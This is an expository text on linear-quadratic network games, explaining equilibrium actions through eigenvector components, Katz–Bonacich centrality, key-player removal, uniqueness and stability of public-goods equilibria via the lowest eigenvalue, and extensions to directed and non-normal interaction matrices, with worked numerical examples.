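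The three components with eigenvalue 0 had no effect in the first example because the outer players had equal incentives. If their incentives are instead 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the centre's is still 1, the outer average remains 1. The parts along u1 and u5 therefore do not change, and the new part is (0, 2, 0, −1, −1). Its amplification factor is 1/(1 − 0) = 1 for any β. With β = 0.25, the centre still chooses 2.67 and the outer players choose 3.67, 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67. The outer players' actions differ by exactly as much as their incentives because the centre responds only to their total action, which has not changed, so no feedback enlarges or shrinks the differences.

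### Counting walks

Katz–Bonacich centrality gives player i the score

k_i = Σ_t βᵗ · (number of walks of length t that start at i),

where t runs from 0 upwards and the walk of length 0 stays at i. This is the series of best-response rounds with every b_i = 1, so the score equals player i's equilibrium action.

In the star, a walk at the centre can continue in four ways and a walk at an outer player in only one. The numbers of walks of length 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on are 1, 4, 4, 16, 16, … from the centre and 1, 1, 4, 4, 16, … from an outer player. With β = 0.25 the scores are

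centre: 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + … = 2.67

outer player: 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + … = 1.67.

With β = −0.25, the odd-length terms become negative. The centre's terms then cancel in pairs, so its action is exactly 0. An outer player's terms also cancel, except for the initial 1, so its action is 1.

Counting long walks can distinguish players who have the same number of links. In a seven-player network that Golub draws, one player with two links belongs to a dense cluster, and another with two links sits on a tail attached to that cluster. There are 131 walks of length five starting from the first player but only 44 from the second.

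Ballester and colleagues' version of the game also includes a uniform substitutability between all pairs of players. This multiplies everyone's action by the same number, so actions remain proportional to centrality. When incentives differ between players, the equilibrium is a weighted centrality, in which each walk ending at player j counts b_j times.

### Why the first eigenvector has a single sign

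Eigenvector centrality, an older score, makes each player's score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores, with no starting value for anyone, so the scores must form an eigenvector of G. The usual choice is u1, which in the star gives the centre twice the score of an outer player. Ranking players by u1 makes sense only if all its entries have the same sign, which the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees for any connected network with non-negative weights.

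When G is symmetric, the maximum of the sum Σ_i Σ_j g_ij v(i)v(j) over vectors v of length 1 is λ1, and only eigenvectors for λ1 reach it. Replacing every entry of such an eigenvector with its absolute value cannot lower any term of the sum, because no g_ij is negative. The new vector therefore also reaches the maximum, so it is an eigenvector for λ1 with no negative entries.

No entry of this eigenvector can be zero. If player i's entry were zero, the eigenvector equation would make the weighted sum of the neighbours' entries zero too. Since no entry is negative, each neighbour's entry would then be zero. The same argument would apply to their neighbours, and so on through the connected network until every entry was zero, which is impossible for an eigenvector.

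The original vector cannot have mixed signs either. If it did, adding it to its absolute-value version would give an eigenvector for λ1 with some zero entries and some positive ones, which we have just ruled out. Every eigenvector for λ1 therefore has entries of a single sign. Two such vectors cannot be perpendicular, so λ1 occurs only once. The other eigenvectors are perpendicular to u1, so they must mix positive and negative entries, as u5 does in the star.

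### The limit under strong complements

As β rises towards 1/λ1, the equilibrium becomes proportional to u1. To prove it, multiply the equilibrium by 1 − βλ1:

(1 − βλ1)a = (u1 · b)u1 + Σ_{k≥2} [(1 − βλ1)/(1 − βλ_k)] (u_k · b)u_k.

The numerator in each bracket goes to zero, while the denominator goes to 1 − λ_k/λ1, which is positive because λ_k is below λ1. So only the first term remains. Since u1 has only positive entries, u1 · b is positive if no incentive is negative and at least one is positive. In *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, Bonacich and Lloyd (2001) prove the result this way for equal incentives.

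Benzi and Klymko (2013), in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*, prove this limit for a wider family of scores, but they assume that λ1 exceeds every other eigenvalue in absolute value. The star violates this assumption because its last eigenvalue is −2. They handle such cases by adding a small multiple of the identity to G and then shrinking that multiple to zero. This game doesn't need that step, because the factor on u5 tends to one half. Golub states the limit in a form that includes the star.

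Moderate values of β leave the star some way from the limit.

| β | Factor on u1 | Factor on u5 | Centre | Outer player | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 0.56 | 7.22 | 3.89 | 1.86 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.53 | 14.74 | 7.63 | 1.93 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 0.51 | 74.75 | 37.63 | 1.99 |
| towards 0.50 | unbounded | 0.50 | unbounded | unbounded | 2 |

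At β = 0.25, u1 accounts for 98.8 percent of the squared length of the action vector. Yet the centre's action is only 1.6 times an outer player's, while the corresponding ratio in u1 is 2. A high share of squared length is therefore weak evidence that u1 describes individual players' actions well.

The gap is wider in larger stars. With 100 outer players, the centre's entry in u1 is ten times an outer player's, but halfway to the limit, at β = 0.05, the ratio of actions is 5.7. The centre also accounts for half the squared length of u1, however many outer players there are. This kind of concentration on a few players is called *localization*. *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex* (2018) argues that it makes eigenvector centrality unreliable, and prefers Katz centrality, which uses all the eigenvectors.

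Based on numerical experiments, Benzi and Klymko suggest choosing βλ1 between 0.5 and 0.9 so that a walk-based score adds new information. Below that range, the ranking is close to a ranking by number of links, and above it, the ranking is close to the one given by u1. This advice concerns rankings, but an approximation can rank the players of a star correctly and still be far off on the sizes of their actions, because the centre ranks first at every positive β.

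If the incentives contain u2, the speed of convergence to the limit depends on the spectral gap, λ1 − λ2. Suppose λ2 is 95 percent of λ1, as can happen when two dense groups have few links between them. At βλ1 = 0.9, the factors on the first two components are 10 and 6.9, so u1 hardly dominates. Even at βλ1 = 0.99, the factors are 100 and 16.8, so the second is still about a sixth of the first.

Near the limit, the distribution of incentives also stops mattering. Suppose only one outer player has an incentive, equal to 1. With β = 0.25, that player chooses 1.08, the centre 0.33 and the other three 0.08 each. With β = 0.49, the actions are 7.06, 12.37 and 6.06, in the same order. The centre now chooses the highest action despite having no incentive of its own, and the four outer players choose nearly equal actions.

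### Strong substitutes

Under substitutes the game damps u1 the most, so actions do not tend towards it. u_n has the largest factor, but it cannot serve as a centrality score because it has entries of both signs. In the star with β = −0.49, the formula gives actions of −24.2 for the centre and 12.9 for each outer player, close to a multiple of (−2, 1, 1, 1, 1).

Under substitutes, actions may not grow explosively. If the network is not bipartite, λn is closer to zero than −λ1, so the factor on u_n is still finite when β reaches −1/λ1 (in a triangle, it is 2). Positive incentives may also have no projection onto u_n. For example, equal incentives on the ring of 14 have no projection onto the alternating wave, so they produce equal actions however strong the substitution is. By contrast, positive incentives always have a positive projection onto u1, the component that grows explosively under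 complements.

In sociology, Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, proposed using centrality with a negative β for bargaining, where having partners with few alternatives is an advantage. He applied it to experiments by Cook and colleagues in which five people formed a line and neighbours could split 24 points, with each person making at most one deal per round. The person in the middle is the most central by ordinary measures, but the two people next to the middle earned more, averaging 13.97 points in deals with the middle person and 15.43 in deals with the ends. Centrality with a negative β ranks these two first.

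Bonacich's measure leaves out the walk of length 0 and one power of β, so with b = 1 the equilibrium action is a_i = 1 + βc_i, where c_i is player i's score. When β is negative, the player with the highest score has the lowest action. Bramoullé and Kranton solve the game on the same line of five with β = −0.3. The actions are 0.84 at the ends, 0.67 in the middle and 0.55 for the two players in between, who are the most powerful by Bonacich's measure.

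### Removing a player

Ballester and colleagues ask which player's removal would reduce total activity the most, and they call this person the key player. One of their applications is crime, where a player's removal might be an arrest. With b = 1 and complements, removing player i reduces the total by

k_i² / m_ii,

where m_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of (I − βG)⁻¹, the discounted count of walks that start and end at i.

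Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, derive the formula by splitting each walk through i at its first visit there. They also mention an approach from earlier work that gives a quick proof by treating removal as a cut in player i's incentive, b_i. Removing player i affects the others in the same way as bringing a_i to zero. Each unit cut from b_i lowers a_i by m_ii, so bringing a_i from k_i to zero takes a cut of k_i/m_ii. Because G is symmetric, each unit cut also lowers the total action by k_i, so the full cut lowers it by k_i²/m_ii, which is the formula.

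In the star with β = 0.25, total activity is 9.33. The centre has k = 2.67 and m = 1.33, so removing it reduces the total by 5.33, leaving four isolated players with a total of 4. Half of this reduction is the centre's own activity, and the other half comes from the outer players, who each cut back from 1.67 to 1. Removing an outer player reduces the total by 2.56. If the centre stays but loses its incentive, the total falls by only 2.67, because the centre still responds to its neighbours and passes their influence on.

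The key player need not be the most central one. In an example from Ballester and colleagues, one player connects two groups of five. The members of each group are all linked to each other, and the connecting player is linked to two members of each group. With β = 0.2, each of these four contacts has a Katz–Bonacich centrality of 9.17, and the connecting player has 8.33. The first eigenvector also ranks the contacts highest. But removing the connecting player reduces total centrality by 41.67, while removing a contact reduces it by 40.33. With β = 0.1, when long walks count for less, a contact is the key player.

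An eigenvector of G describes patterns in a fixed network, whereas removing a player changes the network and therefore its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The difference is greatest near the limit, where u1 describes actions best. As β approaches 1/λ1, k_i² grows in proportion to u1(i)²/(1 − βλ1)² and m_ii in proportion to u1(i)²/(1 − βλ1), so u1(i) cancels from the ratio k_i²/m_ii. Removing any player lowers the largest eigenvalue and stops the explosive feedback, so almost all activity disappears whoever leaves. In the star with β = 0.49, removing the centre eliminates 98 percent of activity and removing one outer player eliminates 89 percent.

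If everyone has the same number of links, all players tie on both centralities, and the key player is the one with the smallest m_ii. *Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) gives an example in which comparing m_ii is enough to find the key player. It also shows that a group is more important if its members have high centralities and few walks among themselves.

For this reason, picking the best player to remove and then the best of those who remain can miss the best pair. In the eleven-player example with β = 0.2, removing the connecting player and then a contact leaves a total of 35, while removing one contact from each group leaves 24.4. The principal components are more useful for choosing whose incentives to change when everyone stays in the game, as a later section on a planner shows.

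## Local public goods: when actions cannot fall below zero

The equilibrium formula can give negative actions, as it did for the centre of the star, so this section requires every action to be at least zero. With this constraint, a game can have several equilibria, and in the stable ones some players may choose zero. The section also drops the earlier assumption that |β|λ1 is below 1, because the constraint keeps actions bounded when they are substitutes.

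### Topping up what the neighbours provide

A local public good benefits the person who provides it and that person's neighbours. When a farmer tries out a new seed, for example, the farmers next door also learn whether it works. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, analyse this game and others with the same best responses. Player i contributes a_i, and each unit from a neighbour is worth δ units of i's own. The payoff is

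B_i(a_i + δ Σ_j g_ij a_j) − c_i a_i,

where c_i is the cost per unit and the benefit B_i rises by less with each extra unit. Let b_i be the amount at which one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. Player i tops up the neighbours' contributions to b_i, or contributes nothing if they already reach it:

a_i = max(0, b_i − δ Σ_j g_ij a_j).

Apart from the floor at zero, this is the best response from the linear-quadratic game with β = −δ, so the equilibria are the same as in that game when its actions also cannot fall below zero.

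Players who contribute are active and the rest are inactive. Write A for the set of active players and G_A for the part of G that links them to each other. In equilibrium, the active players' contributions solve

(I + δG_A) a_A = b_A,

and each inactive player i receives enough from active neighbours, meaning that δ Σ_j g_ij a_j is at least b_i. We could find every equilibrium by testing each possible set A, but fifty players have about 10¹⁵ such sets. A single function of all the actions tells us much more quickly whether there can be more than one equilibrium.

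### The potential function

The function is

φ(a) = b·a − a·(I + δG)a/2.

To see what it does, differentiate it with respect to a_i. The product a·Ga contains a_i a_j twice, once with weight g_ij and once with weight g_ji, so the derivative is

b_i − a_i − δ Σ_j ½(g_ij + g_ji) a_j.

If G is symmetric, the average of g_ij and g_ji is g_ij. The derivative of φ with respect to a_i is then b_i − a_i − δ Σ_j g_ij a_j, the same as the derivative of player i's payoff in the quadratic version of the game. A player who switches to a best response therefore maximizes φ given the other players' actions, which makes φ a potential function for the game. If G is not symmetric, φ is a potential function for a different game, in which the averaged weights replace the original ones.

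Actions are in equilibrium when no player can raise φ by changing only their own action. So the slope of φ is zero in each active player's action, and zero or negative in each inactive player's. These are also the first-order conditions for maximising φ over non-negative actions.

The principal components split φ into n separate terms:

φ(a) = Σ_k [(u_k·b)(u_k·a) − (1 + δλ_k)(u_k·a)²/2].

Each term is a parabola in one projection of the actions, and its curvature, 1 + δλ_k, is the reciprocal of the amplification factor. If the curvature is positive, the parabola peaks at u_k·a = (u_k·b)/(1 + δλ_k), which is the equilibrium formula. The floor at zero prevents us from maximising each parabola separately, because changing one projection changes several players' actions and may push one of them below zero.

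The smallest curvature is 1 + δλn. It is positive if

δ < 1/|λn|.

In that case every parabola opens downwards, so φ is strictly concave and only one point satisfies the first-order conditions, whether or not actions can fall below zero. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium. This is Bramoullé and colleagues' uniqueness theorem. Its proof uses symmetry both to make φ a potential function and to split φ along perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues.

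If δ is above 1/|λn|, the parabola along u_n opens upwards. At any equilibrium where everyone is active, a small move along u_n in either direction then raises φ, so the equilibrium is a saddle point. Bramoullé and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if players who adjust gradually towards their best responses return to it after any small disturbance. They show that the stable equilibria are the strict local peaks of φ. Above the threshold, every stable equilibrium therefore has at least one inactive player.

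The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary. In the star with four outer players and b = 1, λn is −2, so the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium only for δ below 0.5, but the equilibrium is in fact unique for every δ below 1. In that equilibrium, once δ reaches 0.25, the outer players contribute 1 each and the centre contributes nothing. The centre is therefore inactive at δ = 0.3, where the condition holds, which contradicts a remark in *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (Preciado, Oh and Jadbabaie, 2011) that everyone is active whenever the condition holds.

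The condition is also necessary when all players have the same number of links, d, and the same incentive, b. Everyone contributing b/(1 + δd) is then an equilibrium for any δ. Above the threshold, φ still has a maximum, which is an equilibrium where some players contribute nothing, so there are at least two equilibria.

### Four players

In this example, four players have b = 1 and δ = 0.6. The first network is a square, with players 1, 2, 3 and 4 linked in a ring in that order. Adding a link between players 1 and 3 gives the second network in the table, and also linking players 2 and 4 gives the complete network.

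| Network | λn | 1/\|λn\| | Equilibria at δ = 0.6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | −2 | 0.50 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 1.82 |
| | | | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Square with one diagonal | −1.56 | 0.64 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Complete | −1 | 1 | (0.36, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36) | 1.43 |

In the square, the equal equilibrium is unstable. Suppose players 1 and 3 contribute 0.01 more than 0.45 and players 2 and 4 contribute 0.01 less. Player 1's neighbours now provide 0.02 less in total, so player 1 wants to contribute 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 more than 0.45. Because 0.012 exceeds the original 0.01, the gap between the two pairs widens until one pair provides everything. These resulting equilibria are stable because each inactive player receives 1.2 from the neighbours, well above 1.

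The same disturbance dies out in the complete network. Player 1 is now also linked to player 3, whose extra contribution of 0.01 offsets half of the neighbours' cuts, so player 1 wants to contribute only 0.006 more than before.

With one diagonal, δ = 0.6 is just below the threshold, and in the only equilibrium players 1 and 3, who have three neighbours each, are inactive. In the square without the diagonal, either this pair or the other pair could be the inactive one.

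The total contribution in the table goes from at most 2 to 2 and then to 1.43. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that adding links or raising δ can never increase the highest total contribution across equilibria. When b = 1, the equation for active players implies that a·(I + δG)a equals the total contribution, so φ is half the total at any equilibrium. A new link or a higher δ lowers φ or leaves it unchanged at every point, so its maximum cannot rise, and neither can the highest total. Individual contributions can still rise. Adding one diagonal to the square, starting from the equal equilibrium, raises the contributions of players 2 and 4 from 0.45 to 1.

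Exactly at the threshold, φ is flat along u_n and there can be infinitely many equilibria. In the square with δ = 0.5, any list of the form (x, 1 − x, x, 1 − x) with x between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and the actions in each sum to 2.

### Invertibility, uniqueness and convergence

Three conditions on δ are easy to confuse because they all have the same critical value for two linked players and for the square, though not for the complete network.

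| Condition | What it guarantees | Square | Complete network of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + δλ_k ≠ 0 for every k | I + δG has an inverse | δ ≠ 0.5 | δ ≠ 1 |
| δ < 1/\|λn\| | One equilibrium with the floor | δ < 0.5 | δ < 1 |
| δ < 1/λ1 | Simultaneous best responses settle | δ < 0.5 | δ < 0.33 |

The first condition guarantees only that the equations have one solution when actions may be negative. In the square with δ = 0.6, the matrix I + δG has an inverse, and the formula gives an action of 0.45 for every player. Of the three equilibria with nonnegative actions, this is the one players are least likely to reach.

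The complete network with δ = 0.6 meets the second condition but not the third. Suppose all four players start at zero and move simultaneously. Each sees no contributions and chooses 1. Each then sees 3 units from the neighbours, worth 1.8, and drops to zero. The table compares this with a process in which everyone moves only halfway to their best response.

| Round | Full best response | Halfway |
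| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Limit | none | 0.36 |

The simultaneous process can fail to converge even when it starts close to the equilibrium. If everyone starts at 0.4, their actions go to 0.28, 0.50, 0.11, 0.81 and 0, and then alternate between 1 and 0. The equal pattern has eigenvalue 3, so each full round multiplies a shared error by −1.8 until actions reach zero and cannot fall further. If everyone moves only a fraction θ of the way toward their best response, each round multiplies the error along u_k by 1 − θ(1 + δλ_k). For the equal pattern this is 1 − 2.8θ, which lies between −1 and 1 if θ is below 0.71. When all the curvatures are positive, small enough steps shrink every component of the error.

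Players can also avoid the cycle by taking turns. If they start from zero and respond in order, their contributions are (1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.06) after one round and (0.44, 0.47, 0.36, 0.24) after three rounds. Each move raises φ, which has only one peak. Simultaneous moves can lower φ because each player reacts to contributions that the others are about to change.

Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, find similar cycles when a neighbour's unit is a perfect substitute for one's own (δ = 1). In a triangle, the process does not settle if players move two thirds or more of the way to their best responses. If players instead move one at a time in random order, or all at once in steps that shrink to zero, the process has the same stable outcomes as continuous adjustment.

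The condition for a unique equilibrium can be much weaker than the condition for simultaneous best responses to converge. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) point out in *A variational inequality framework for network games* that λ1 in a complete network grows with the number of players while λn stays at −1. With 101 players, the equilibrium is unique for any δ below 1, but simultaneous best responses converge only if δ is below 0.01.

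Under complements, φ is concave under the same condition that makes the rounds settle, |δ|λ1 < 1, because δ is negative and the lowest eigenvalue of δG is therefore −|δ|λ1. When |δ|λ1 is above 1, positive incentives make actions grow without limit unless they also have an upper bound, such as 24 hours in a day. With such a bound, an equilibrium always exists, and players at the upper bound are stuck there just as inactive players are stuck at zero.

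### Components of the active network

When some players are inactive, the component formula still applies, but only to the active players and with the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G_A, which can be very different from those of G. Bramoullé and colleagues describe the equilibria of four players in a line. The lowest eigenvalue of G is −1.62, so the threshold for δ is 0.62. With δ = 0.7 and b = 1, one stable equilibrium is (1, 0, 0.59, 0.59).

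Players 1, 3 and 4 are active. Player 1 has no active neighbour, while players 3 and 4 are linked to each other. The components of G_A are therefore player 1 alone, the sum of players 3 and 4, and the difference between them. Their eigenvalues are 0, 1 and −1, and their amplification factors are 1, 0.59 and 3.33. Each eigenvector of the full line has non-zero entries for all four players.

Suppose player 4's incentive rises by 0.1. This adds 0.05 to both players along the sum component, and +0.05 for player 4 and −0.05 for player 3 along the difference component. Multiplying by the factors gives

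player 4: 0.05 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 3.33 = 0.20

player 3: 0.05 × 0.59 − 0.05 × 3.33 = −0.14.

Players 1 and 2 do not change their contributions. Player 2 still receives slightly more than 1 from its neighbours, so it has no reason to contribute. Bramoullé and Kranton observe that players held at a limit in this way stop small shocks from spreading. But if player 4's incentive rises by more than about 0.12, player 3 cuts back so far that player 2 starts to contribute, and these components no longer apply.

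Stability also depends on G_A. If every inactive player receives strictly more than needed, the equilibrium is stable if and only if δ is below 1/|λn(G_A)|, where λn(G_A) is the lowest eigenvalue of G_A. In the line, this eigenvalue is −1 and the limit is 1. Removing players from a network either moves its lowest eigenvalue closer to zero or leaves it unchanged, so an equilibrium with fewer active players can be stable when the equilibrium with everyone active is not. Bramoullé and colleagues also show that the active set of a stable equilibrium never contains the active set of another equilibrium.

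This test can mislead when an inactive player receives exactly b_i, so that it would contribute if it received any less. In the star with four outer players, b = 1 and δ = 1, there is an equilibrium in which the centre contributes 1 and the others nothing. It passes the test because its only active player has no active neighbours, but it is unstable. If the centre contributes slightly less than 1, each outer player wants to fill the whole gap. Together they provide four times the missing amount, so the centre cuts back further. The equilibrium in which each outer player contributes 1 and the centre nothing is stable.

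For δ = 1, Bervoets and Faure replace the eigenvalue test with a simple check. An equilibrium is a local peak of φ if and only if each connected group of active players, together with the players linked to it who are on the verge of contributing, has everyone linked to everyone else. The star's equilibrium with an active centre fails this check because the outer players are not linked to each other. Two linked players pass it, and they can split a total contribution of 1 in any way. No single split is stable, but players who start near the set of splits return to it.

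Such sets of equilibria are very common at δ = 1. Bervoets and Faure examined every network of up to ten players and found that at least 99.5 percent of the ten-player networks have a continuum of equilibria. Continua are much less of a problem at other values of δ, since a given network allows them at only finitely many values.

### Which networks have a very negative lowest eigenvalue

As the odd rings illustrated, the lowest eigenvalue depends on how nearly the players divide into two groups with all links between them. To put a number on this, give each player in one group the value 1/√n and each player in the other −1/√n. This vector has length 1, so the sum Σ_i Σ_j g_ij v(i)v(j) cannot be less than λn. Working out the sum for links of weight 1 gives Bramoullé and colleagues' bound:

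|λn| ≥ (2/n) × (links between the groups − links within them).

The bound is exact for both the square and the complete network of four. The best division of the square has four links between the groups and none within them, so the bound is (2/4) × (4 − 0) = 2. The best division of the complete network has four links between the groups and two within them, so the bound is (2/4) × (4 − 2) = 1.

The number of links alone does not determine λn or how large δ can be before equal contributions become unstable. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks in which six players have three links each. In one, every link runs between two groups of three, and λn is −3. The other is a prism, two triangles with each corner of one linked to the matching corner of the other, and λn is −2. Equal contributions are stable up to δ = 0.33 in the first network and up to 0.5 in the prism. In a ring of 19 players,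 linking each player to more and more of the nearest others first lowers λn and then raises it. It is lowest, at about −4, when everyone has 14 neighbours, and rises to −1 when everyone is linked to everyone.

One application is research by firms that learn from each other. Two towns each have four firms linked in a ring, and four more links are added. If every firm gets a link to the other town, λn is −3. If only two firms in each town do, and the other two are linked to each other, λn is about −2.24. At δ = 0.4, all eight firms do some research in the second network, but the stable outcomes in the first concentrate research in fewer firms. In one such outcome, four firms do 1 unit each and their neighbours do none.

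The same theory applies when links have different strengths, as in the paper's model of crime. Criminals compete with everyone, but friends reduce each other's costs, so friends are weaker substitutes than strangers. In one example, six people form two groups of three friends. The threshold for the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of substitution effects is −1, because this matrix already includes the interaction strength. With a moderate cost of crime, the eigenvalue is −0.95 and each person commits 0.041 units of crime. A harsher punishment makes friends' help more valuable and lowers the eigenvalue to −1.025. In the stable equilibria, one group then commits no crime and each member of the other commits 0.042 units. Total crime falls by almost half, but the remaining criminals are slightly more active.

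For a large network, the full set of links may be unknown. Preciado and colleagues therefore bound λn using features that can be counted locally, such as links and triangles. Let m2 and m3 be the averages of the squares and cubes of the eigenvalues. They are equal to 2 × links/n and 6 × triangles/n. For any numbers p and q, the average of (λ_k − λn)(p + qλ_k)² cannot be negative, because no eigenvalue is below λn. Applying this to all p and q gives

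λn ≤ [m3 − √(m3² + 4m2³)] / (2m2).

In the complete network of four nodes, m2 = 3 and m3 = 6, so the bound is −1, which is the true value. In the square, m2 = 2 and m3 = 0, so the bound is −1.41, while the true value is −2. Adding triangles while keeping the number of links fixed moves the bound towards zero.

Preciado and colleagues also count cycles of four and five players and account for how links and triangles are distributed, which makes the bound exact for the square. They test the method on 100 pieces of the Facebook friendship network, where the bound on λn is looser than the one on λ1 but follows the true values closely. In one piece of 2,404 people, the counts imply that λn is about −4.9 or lower, so the uniqueness condition fails once δ exceeds about 0.2.

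The bound lies above λn, so we can use it to show that the condition fails but not that it holds. To show that it holds, we need a lower bound on λn. A crude one is minus the largest number of links that any player has, since |λn| cannot exceed λ1, which cannot exceed that number. If no player has more than ten links, any δ below 0.1 guarantees a unique equilibrium.

### Other payoffs, and networks without a potential

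A potential function requires a special kind of symmetry, but we can prove uniqueness without one. Define F(a) = (I + δG)a − b, which is minus the list of slopes of the players' quadratic payoffs. A list of actions a is an equilibrium if and only if

F(a)·(x − a) ≥ 0

for every list x of non-negative actions. This is a variational inequality. It states that, starting from a, no change that respects the floor is worthwhile for any player.

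Now suppose that a is an equilibrium for incentives b, and a′ for incentives b′. Put x = a′ in the inequality for a, put x = a in the inequality for a′, and add the two. The result is

(a − a′)·(I + δG)(a − a′) ≤ (b − b′)·(a − a′).

If G is symmetric, the left side is at least 1 + δλn times the squared length of a − a′. The right side is at most the length of b − b′ times the length of a − a′. So if δ is below 1/|λn|,

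length of (a − a′) ≤ length of (b − b′) / (1 + δλn).

If b = b′, then a = a′, which proves uniqueness again. The inequality also shows that the largest amplification factor still limits the response to a change in incentives, even if some players are inactive or become active as incentives change. For example, in the complete network with δ = 0.6, the length of the change in actions is at most 2.5 times the length of the change in incentives. Parise and Ozdaglar prove a more general bound that also covers players who choose several actions.

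Their uniqueness condition for substitutes on symmetric networks does not require quadratic payoffs either. Let κ1 be the slowest rate at which a player's marginal payoff falls as the player's own action rises, and κ2 the fastest rate at which it falls as the neighbours' total action rises. For a broad class of payoffs, the equilibrium is unique if κ1 > κ2|λn|. In the quadratic game, κ1 = 1 and κ2 = δ, so the condition becomes 1 > δ|λn|. Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, also relates uniqueness and the effects of shocks to the lowest eigenvalue, the curvature of payoffs and the strength of interaction.

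Parise and Ozdaglar object that Melo's approach relies on strong monotonicity, which requires (F(a) − F(a′))·(a − a′) to be at least some positive multiple of the squared length of a − a′. This can fail when players differ in how strongly they respond to others. Suppose that in a complete network of ten players, one player cuts back by 0.9 for each unit the others contribute, and the rest cut back by only 0.01. The condition κ1 > κ2|λn| holds, since 1 > 0.9, but F is not strongly monotone. Parise and Ozdaglar show that F still has a weaker property that is enough for uniqueness, so the conclusion holds, although the argument for it must be corrected.

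They also analyse games in which actions are neither always complements nor always substitutes. In one example, each of two contestants works harder as the other does, up to a point, and then becomes discouraged. Their theory guarantees a unique equilibrium when the parameter for the strength of this reaction is below 0.2, but the equilibrium remains unique up to 0.49. Beyond that, two more equilibria appear in which one contestant works hard and the other does little, much as in the square.

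If influence is not mutual, the product (a − a′)·G(a − a′) depends only on the average of G and its transpose, (G + Gᵀ)/2, which is always symmetric. Bramoullé and colleagues note that the equilibrium is therefore unique if δ is below 1/|λ|, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of this averaged matrix. Its eigenvalues can be quite different from those of G. For example, if player 1 affects player 2 but not the reverse, both eigenvalues of G are 0, while those of the averaged matrix are 0.5 and −0.5.

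## One-way influence: normal and non-normal interaction matrices

Many influences are one-sided or unequal. A city that cleans its stretch of a river helps the cities downstream but gets nothing back, and a small firm may watch a large rival that ignores it. Golub therefore regards symmetry as a strong assumption. When g_ij and g_ji differ, the equilibrium is still a = (I − βG)⁻¹b, and repeated best responses still converge if the spectral radius of βG is below 1. The principal components are less robust, because eigenvalues can be complex, eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, and some matrices have too few eigenvectors to build every pattern of incentives.

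### A directed ring

Four players, numbered 0 to 3, sit in a ring. Each responds only to the next player, with weight 1, and player 3 responds to player 0. Multiplying a pattern by G gives each player the next player's entry, so the pattern moves one place back around the ring.

Four such moves return every pattern to where it started, so each eigenvalue satisfies λ⁴ = 1. The solutions are 1, i, −1 and −i. Here i is the square root of −1; as a subscript, it still denotes a player. The size of a complex number x + yi is √(x² + y²), its distance from zero when we plot x horizontally and y vertically. With β = 0.5, the amplification factors are as follows.

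| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Factor | Size of factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| i | (1, i, −1, −i) | 0.8 + 0.4i | 0.89 |
| −1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −i | (1, −i, −1, i) | 0.8 − 0.4i | 0.89 |

Incentives are real numbers, so the two complex eigenvectors always appear in them together. Half their sum is (1, 0, −1, 0), a wave with its peak at player 0. With these incentives, the game multiplies one eigenvector's part by 0.8 + 0.4i and the other's by 0.8 − 0.4i. The imaginary parts cancel, and the actions are (0.8, −0.4, −0.8, 0.4). This is the same wave at 0.89 times its original size, with its peak about 0.3 of a place closer to player 3, who responds to player 0. The size of a complex factor therefore scales the pattern, and its angle shifts the pattern around the ring. Here the angle is 27 degrees, and 90 degrees corresponds to one full place.

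The wave shrinks because successive rounds of best responses partly cancel it. Each round adds a copy of the wave, half the size of the previous one and one place further back. The copy that has moved two places is upside down relative to the original, so it cancels part of the original. With β = −0.5, the constant and alternating patterns exchange their factors. The wave's factor still has size 0.89, but the wave shifts towards player 1 instead.

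### Normal matrices

The method works on the directed ring because its eigenvectors are perpendicular. Matrices with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, real or complex, are exactly the normal matrices, those that satisfy

GGᵀ = GᵀG.

The entry of GGᵀ for players i and j is Σ_k g_ik g_jk, which measures how much the two respond to the same players. The corresponding entry of GᵀG measures how much the same players respond to them. For i = j, normality requires the sum of squared weights on the links through which a player is influenced to equal the sum on the links through which the player influences others. A network with a leader whom others follow and who follows nobody therefore cannot be normal. Every symmetric matrix is normal, and so are some asymmetric ones, such as that of the ring. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) also notes that only directed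 networks can be non-normal, though some directed networks are normal.

For complex vectors, the inner product u_k · b uses the entries of u_k with the signs of their imaginary parts reversed, so that the product of a vector with itself is its squared length. With this change, the derivation for symmetric matrices carries over word for word and gives

(1 − βλ_k)(u_k · a) = u_k · b.

Since the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖a‖² = Σ_k |u_k · a|², where ‖a‖ is the length of the action vector. Substituting the previous equation,

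‖a‖² = Σ_k |u_k · b|² / |1 − βλ_k|².

A component's effect on the size of the action profile thus depends only on the distance between βλ_k and 1 in the complex plane, and the factor grows as that distance shrinks. As long as the rounds settle, βλ_k is less than one unit from zero and therefore less than two units from 1, so every factor is greater than one half, as in the symmetric game.

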